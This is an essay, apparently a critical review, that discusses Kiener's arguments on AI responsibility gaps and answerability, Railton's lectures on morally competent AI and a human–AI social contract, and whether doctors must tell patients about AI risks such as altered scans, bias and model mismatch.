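Kiener thinks an abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma. Too many people are responsible for victims to hold them all answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. With a responsibility gap, people lack the responsibility they want, whereas with abundance "we cannot use what we have". He thinks his view has the advantage of identifying exactly what the problem is, whereas few people who believe in gaps explain why gaps are bad.

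The dilemma seems milder than Kiener suggests. His remarks about contribution suggest a non-arbitrary way to choose whom to ask first. Being the one who has to explain is also not a great injustice. Courts often let an injured person claim the full sum from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide the cost among themselves, and paying is usually a heavier burden than explaining.

The family could also ask the company. In the talk abstract, Kiener counted collectives among the responsible agents, though the published paper is mostly about individuals. Porter and colleagues also accept that institutions can be morally responsible. A company can find out more easily than a family can which of its employees knows the answer. But it may respond as Amazon did about Alexa, by admitting an error without explaining it.

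Kiener responds to the dilemma by reinterpreting what it means to take answerability. In 2022, he argued that people could make themselves answerable by declaring that they were. He now says the strongest objection to this is that nobody can create responsibility from nothing. On his new account, the head of testing doesn't have to create it, because she was already answerable, together with many others. By stepping forward, she permits the family to hold her in particular answerable, so they no longer treat her unjustly by singling her out.

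This resolves the puzzle of how a declaration could make someone answerable for a past harm, but it raises another. Kiener says the child's family is entitled to an answer from the lorry driver. If a crash victim's family is entitled to one from each person involved with the car, it isn't clear why they need anyone's permission to ask. Perhaps they have the right but would use it unfairly by pursuing one person and ignoring the rest. Even then, that person might still owe them an answer, just as a speeding driver has to pay a fine even if the police officer ignores ninety-nine others.

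### What the book adds

In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) brings these arguments together and draws on law to support them. The early table of contents, from his time at Oxford, listed a chapter on AI with "Responsibility Gaps and Moral Repair" in its title, but in the finished book he argues that many people are responsible. There don't seem to be any published reviews yet.

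One of his legal sources is state immunity. Courts in one country generally can't hear certain claims against another state unless that state waives its immunity. The waiver only lets the court deal with a debt the state already owes. Taking answerability does much the same on the new account.

Kiener also discusses reverse burdens of proof in criminal law. The prosecution normally has to prove its case, but sometimes the defendant has to prove a particular point, such as having taken due care. Presumably, a strictly answerable person must likewise show that she was careful, rather than leaving the victims to show that she wasn't. This would begin to answer the question he raised in the ABC post about the burden of proof. It fits a company with good records much better than the contractor, who may be unable to prove anything about one afternoon years ago.

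Kiener calls his method the "legal lead", meaning that philosophers can learn about moral responsibility from the law, just as lawyers can from philosophy. The law is a good source of ideas here, but lawmakers also assign burdens for practical reasons, such as one side holding the evidence, so a legal rule can be sensible without showing what people morally owe each other.

### Is there still a gap in blame?

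An opponent could accept all of this and still say that the gap remains. Perhaps strict answerability isn't genuine moral responsibility, or perhaps it is but there is still nobody to blame, which was the original worry.

Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but missing. So even if strict answerability is not genuine responsibility, it might remove the need for any other kind. Once there is a fair and workable practice of answering to victims, he doubts that blame would serve much further purpose. Blame may still be warranted if the answers reveal fault, but people should not set out to find fault. He challenges those who believe in gaps to explain what else they need.

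This reply is convincing for accidents in which everyone was careful, since there is little point in blaming people who did nothing wrong. But it depends on a fair and workable practice of answerability, and according to Kiener's own dilemma we don't have one yet. His argument also shows less than the "No Gap" in his title suggests. Many people may be answerable for a harm that few or none of them can be blamed for, and someone like Sparrow, who worries about atrocities for which nobody can be held responsible, may not be satisfied with explanations, however many there are.

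### Sharing responsibility

Lang and colleagues apply Kiener's idea of answerability to medical AI, according to *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. They think the main people involved should take on answerability collectively. As in Kiener's 2022 view, there is a gap in responsibility, and people step forward to fill it. But if developers and clinicians step forward together, nobody has to single out one of them.

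Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also understands responsibility as justifying one's conduct to the people it affects, but applies this before any accident has happened. Buddeberg takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that people are jointly responsible for noticing problems, discussing them, and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. Buddeberg also draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea that people who take part in processes that produce injustice share responsibility for them, even if they wouldn't be responsible under the usual model of individual liability.

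This responsibility is even more widespread than Kiener's, so it is even less help to a family that wants to know whom to ask. It is more useful before anything goes wrong, because people who share responsibility for assigning tasks can decide in advance who will answer for a car or a hiring program, as Kiener recommended in the ABC post. Victims would then not have to choose whom to ask.

Buddeberg also points out that if nobody understands why an AI system reached a result, the person supervising it can't justify the result and can at best explain the intentions behind using the system. Kiener can accept this, because strict answerability doesn't require a detailed report of what happened. A family might accept an answer without such a report from a lorry driver, who has nothing more to tell them, but they have less reason to accept one from a company that chose to sell a system it didn't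 understand.

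## Can people understand and trust AI systems, and what should patients be told?

Peter Railton lectured at Oxford in May 2022, and Kiener's post about the lectures appeared on 5 June, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2022 Lectures* page. Railton asks how systems such as self-driving cars could become sensitive to harm, fairness, deception and other things that matter morally, and he mostly leaves superintelligence aside.

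Railton (2022) doubts that anyone can program morality into a machine as a list of rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A household robot that obeyed it could not let its owner drive to work, which would risk harm, or lock her in, which would cause it. Better rules wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would also have to recognise when they applied, just as someone needs more than a grammar book to hold a conversation in Finnish. Railton therefore thinks machines will have to learn moral competence, much as children do.

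In *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Kiener is interested in two ideas from the lectures. One is that research on human and animal minds can help explain AI, and vice versa. The other is that a new social contract could govern dealings between people and AI systems, even though these systems won't be full moral agents in the foreseeable future.

### Minds and machines

Kiener finds the comparison with minds promising because the brain partly inspired the design of neural networks. What scientists know about how brains acquire moral capacities might therefore carry over to AI. AI may also teach people about themselves. Lee Sedol, a many-times world champion of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo and later said that moves he used to think creative now seemed conventional. His remark shows that a player learned from a machine's moves, but it doesn't tell us much about how human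 creativity works.

Railton has better evidence. For years, engineers tried to write down the visual features that identify objects. Networks trained on large numbers of images did better and, as Railton explains, ended up organised rather like the visual cortex, although nobody had designed them that way. Their early layers respond to edges, and later layers respond to combinations of edges and then to more complex shapes.

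In discussing morality, Railton is more interested in motives. Children of about eighteen months will share a reward with a playmate even if an adult has given them all of it. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an authority who wants them to harm someone. Railton thinks such dispositions help people learn language and get along with others, and he suggests building similar ones into AI systems. He uses biology largely to find designs, whereas Kiener uses it more to explain.

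Kiener thinks the comparison has limits because AI can reason in ways alien to people. He mentions support vector machines, which sort data by finding a boundary between categories, sometimes in a space with far more dimensions than anyone can visualise. This isn't a good example, because nobody can visualise what their own brain does when they recognise a friend either, and support vector machines aren't modelled on brains.

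His other example is much better. Suppose an AI system correctly identifies Railton in a photograph. Someone then changes a few pixels, adding what Kiener calls "digital dust", and the system labels the picture as Mount Everest, a tree or Oxford's Radcliffe Camera, though a person would notice no difference. This is an *input attack*, a small, deliberate change to the data that makes the system produce a wrong result. So a network can process edges and shapes in roughly the same order as the brain and still make mistakes that no person would make.

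Railton welcomes the fact that machines differ from people. All scientists are human, so they tend to share blind spots, and a system that sorts data differently might find what they miss. It might also come up with categories that nobody can translate into familiar concepts. Scientists could still accept such categories if they led to successful predictions, as happened with spacetime.

This is plausible for science, but morality has no obvious equivalent of a successful prediction. If a care robot seemed to treat a patient unkindly, no experiment would show whether it had noticed something people had overlooked. Railton's argument requires machines to resemble people more closely in morality than in science, so input attacks are a bigger problem for him than Kiener suggests.

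### Can a machine be party to a contract?

Railton calls AI systems potential *allies*. An ally is more than a tool because it is an agent, but it needn't be conscious or have moral feelings. Railton uses "agent" as engineers do, for a system that has something like goals and beliefs, compares possible actions, chooses one and learns from the result.

Kiener draws on Thomas Hobbes to support the idea of a contract with such agents. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that people can escape a state of war by agreeing on common rules. He defined reason as "nothing but Reckoning", the adding and subtracting of consequences, and Kiener points out that machines can do this too. Kiener adds that Hobbes's absolute sovereign, the Leviathan, is arguably an artificial and machine-like agent.

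The lectures rely on a different part of Hobbes. Railton discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate. In his version, each gets three units of value if both cooperate and one if neither does. But each gets more by refusing, whatever the other does. Two agents who consider only their own advantage will therefore both refuse and get one unit each. Railton reads Hobbes's laws of nature as advice on how to avoid this outcome: seek peace first, repay goodwill, and pardon those who repent. He calls agents who behave like this *reasonable*, as opposed to merely rational and self-interested.

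If Railton is right, a machine qualifies for the contract only if it can reckon and also gives some weight to how others fare, which not every machine will do. The Leviathan doesn't help Kiener much either, because Hobbes's subjects make the contract with one another, and the sovereign they create by it isn't a party to it.

Railton's main example is traffic. Two self-driving cars arrive at a Y-shaped junction where neither has priority. If each weighs only its own journey and finds no advantage in letting the other go first, they may both wait all day. If each gives some weight to the other's journey, one will yield. Cars can also yield too readily. According to Railton, drivers in California learned that they could cut in front of Waymo's self-driving cars, which would stop and wait, so the cars had to become more assertive. He suggests that regulators could check whether a system is reasonable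 in Hobbes's sense before licensing it.

But if engineers choose the cars' goals and regulators approve them, it isn't clear that the cars have agreed to anything. The contract could just be an agreement among people about how to build cars. Railton gives a partial answer in an interview with the Oxford philosopher Katrien Devolder (2022). He says that a system acts on its own ranking of outcomes once it is running, even if someone else supplied the ranking. Children also get many of their values from other people, but they can later reject a bargain their parents made for them, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a car to do so.

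### Interests, trust and accountability

Kiener doubts that AI systems have interests, benefit, deserve trust or bear accountability as parties to a social contract normally do. He reports that several audience members, including the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, argued that an interest is something whose satisfaction increases well-being, and that AI systems have no such interests because they have no well-being. Railton conceded that AI systems differ in this way but insisted that a system has genuine interests if events can advance its objectives.

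In the third lecture, Railton defends this broader sense with the example of an Oxford-style college. Everyone on the governing board might personally want to sell the college's oil shares and still vote against it, because selling would be bad for the college. The college isn't conscious, and its interests aren't just those of the board. This shows that we can speak literally of interests without consciousness. However, people probably care about a college's interests because of the students and scholars it serves, since it would be odd to worry about its income if nobody would ever study or work there again.

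Railton thinks people can also wrong a machine. Suppose an AI system that trades in financial markets lends you money it has accumulated, and you don't pay it back. He says in the interview that this seems unfair, and not only because it might harm other people. Anyone who shares McMahan's view will probably disagree. The dispute matters a great deal if the contract is supposed to establish what people owe to machines. It matters less for traffic rules, because engineers can predict what a car will do from its objectives, whether or not anything is good or bad *for* the car. Kiener's doubt about whether AI can benefit from cooperation concerns the same issue.

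Kiener also distinguishes trust from reliance. A friend who promises to help you move house and doesn't turn up betrays your trust, but a computer that breaks down while you are writing a blog post only frustrates your reliance on it. Kiener concludes that Railton uses "trust" in a more limited sense than people do when they talk about trusting each other.

He is right, but reliance may be enough for much of what Railton wants. Railton describes Vietnamese junctions where motorbikes, cars and pedestrians cross in a continuous stream without traffic lights, each expecting the others to keep out of the way. A self-driving car could join in if the others could predict its movements. But they would lose the chance to resent it if it cut in. Resentment helps to keep people honest, so machines would need some other check. Railton proposes reputation scores, like those passengers and drivers give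 each other on ride-hailing apps.

Accountability is harder to replace. Kiener says that AI systems are not yet accountable in any morally relevant sense, and that Railton agrees. But in the interview, Railton allows that an artificial agent can have a contractual obligation, at least in the sense that it will lose the contract if it doesn't deliver. That is different from owing someone an explanation, which is what Kiener cares about most.

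This objection still applies to the more capable AI agents of 2026. A user can ask an agent why it booked the wrong flight and get a fluent reply, which is roughly what Railton hoped for from systems that combine language with action. But the reply may not describe what caused the mistake, and any penalty falls on the agent's owner. A user who wants someone to answer for the mistake still has to turn to the people who built or deployed the agent.

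### The altered scan

Kiener had already discussed input attacks in a 2020 paper on black-box AI in medicine. He argued that doctors must sometimes tell patients about the risks of such systems, because otherwise the patients' consent may not be properly informed, and so may be invalid. Doctors may have a duty to warn patients even when treatment doesn't require consent, which Kiener thinks is true of prescribing a drug.

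Whether a doctor must disclose a risk depends on its *nature*, meaning how bad the harm would be, and its *likelihood*. Both depend partly on the patient. Slight paralysis of the hand is bad for anyone but worse for a concert pianist. Kiener draws on *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. On this view, a doctor may have to mention a risk of paralysis even if it is well below 1%.

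Suppose a patient's MRI scan shows harmless tissue, which an AI system would classify as benign with more than 99% confidence. An attacker breaks into the computer where the hospital stores its images and changes some of the scan's pixels. The system now classifies the tissue as malignant, again with more than 99% confidence, and the patient may undergo surgery or chemotherapy for a cancer she doesn't have. The attacker never touched the AI system, so it contains no trace of the attack. Even if the hospital discovers the break-in, it may not be able to tell whether anyone altered the images.

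The nature of this risk is a clear reason to disclose it. Kiener adds that the patient would be the victim of a deliberate wrong, which people mind more than an accident. His evidence that the risk is likely to materialise is weaker. He notes that attacks on hospitals were becoming more common and that some types of cyber-attack had increased by 600% during the COVID-19 pandemic, but these were conventional attacks and don't show that anyone was altering scans.

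Some American courts have held that doctors need to disclose only risks that are *inherent* in a procedure, meaning inseparable from it. An opponent could say that an attack on a scan is a criminal risk, not a medical one, and that doctors aren't criminologists. Kiener replies that during an input attack the system works normally and the doctor does nothing wrong, yet the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. The attack doesn't exploit a bug that someone could fix. He concludes that the risk is inherent because every procedure that uses this sort of AI is vulnerable.

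This argument moves too quickly from vulnerability to risk. Every operation leaves the patient unable to defend herself, but a stabbing by an intruder isn't an inherent risk of surgery. The likelihood of an input attack depends on how well the hospital protects its images. The patient is in most danger if nobody checks the system's reading of the scan. The change is invisible, so a radiologist who examines the altered scan will see the same harmless tissue as before and may realise that the system is wrong.

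Kiener has two further arguments that don't depend on the word "inherent". First, a reasonable person who wanted to know about a risk would hardly lose interest on learning that it involved a crime. Second, suppose two treatments are identical except that one uses AI and offers an extra benefit. The doctor has to mention the benefit so that the patient can choose, and leaving out the accompanying risk would be one-sided. These arguments are more convincing, but they still require the risk to be likely enough to matter.

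Kiener's article for The Conversation presents the argument to a wider audience and relies less on input attacks. He says that patients should know about cyber-risks even if these aren't inherent, because they will be an inevitable part of computerised medicine. He opens with the case of a woman who died in September 2020 after hackers disabled a Düsseldorf hospital's computers and an ambulance had to take her elsewhere. German prosecutors later concluded that they could not show that the delay had caused her death. *Cyber-risks and medical ethics* (2024), Kiener's chapter in a book edited by David Edmonds, argues that medical practice will inevitably have to change.

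### Bias and mismatch

AI systems can also be biased. Black women with breast cancer are less likely than white women to be tested for certain high-risk mutations, so a system that relies on test results may misjudge their risk. Kiener gives two reasons for warning patients about AI bias, even though nobody expects doctors to warn them about their own biases. First, patients tend to assume machines are free of human prejudice, so saying nothing about AI bias is more likely to mislead them. Second, patients can hold a doctor responsible if the doctor's own prejudice harms them. But if they validly consent to the use of AI, they take on the risk of its bias and give up a later complaint, provided the doctor met professional standards.

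The first reason depends on what patients believe, so it weakens as more of them hear about biased AI. The second fits badly with Kiener's later work. If a careful lorry driver must answer for an accident, a careful doctor who chose to use a biased system should presumably answer for the harm it does, whatever the patient signed.

A *mismatch* arises when a system relies on an assumption that is true of most patients but not of a particular patient. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low risk. The ranking was statistically correct because hospitals usually treated these patients more aggressively, which lowered their risk. But a doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home might deny them the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers could spot this problem because they could inspect the model,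 and it might go unnoticed in a black-box system.

Doctors don't normally have to tell patients that the research behind a risk estimate might be flawed. Kiener thinks a mismatch is different because AI offers *personalised* estimates. A doctor who tells a patient about this advantage should also say how a personalised estimate can go wrong. That seems fair, but telling the patient does little to fix the problem. If the doctor knows that the model is wrong about asthma, she should ignore its prediction. If she doesn't know, she can give only a general warning, and the patient is even less able to find the mistake than she is.

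### The case against telling patients

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley denies that doctors have an ethical duty to tell patients that they use AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), he rejects arguments for such a duty based on risk, patients' rights, what is material to patients' decisions, and autonomy. Kiener makes a version of the argument from risk, though he claims only that disclosure is required in some circumstances. The two views conflict in those cases, because a doctor can't explain the risks of an AI system without revealing that she uses one.

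Hatherley's most interesting suggestion is that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping others avoid accountability for improper uses of AI. For example, a hospital could buy a system without testing it on patients like its own, add a line about AI to the consent form, and later tell an injured patient that she accepted the risk. Kiener makes this worry worse in his second argument about bias, where he claims that valid consent moves responsibility for some harms from doctor to patient. He could avoid the problem by dropping that argument, since patients can be entitled to know about a risk without giving up their right to complain about it.

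Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*. They think doctors generally needn't mention AI that only supports their decisions, but must get specific consent for AI that makes decisions itself. For example, an anaesthetist needn't ask permission to use a monitor that estimates how deeply unconscious a patient is, but should ask before using a system that sets the dose. Doctors also need consent if an AI system predicts a future heart-rhythm disorder from a normal ECG, because they can't verify the prediction and the patient may take blood thinners for life as a result. Data protection law may separately require hospitals to tell patients if they send patient data to an outside company.

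This distinction works well for the altered scan. A radiologist who reads the scan herself offers some protection against the attack, so there is less reason to warn the patient about it. If the hospital acts on the system's output alone, the patient should know. But the line isn't always clear in practice, because a radiologist with a hundred scans to read may officially make every decision and still rarely disagree with the system. Shaw and colleagues also suggest that doctors may one day have to tell patients when they are *not* using AI, if doing without it makes treatment riskier. Kiener doesn't consider this possibility.

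Some American states now require disclosure. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required hospitals and clinics to say when generative AI has written a message about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Since September 2025, Texas's Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Neither law requires doctors or hospitals to explain what could go wrong. A Texan doctor could comply without mentioning altered scans, biased data or asthma. That would give Kiener little of what he wants, and many of Hatherley's worries would remain.
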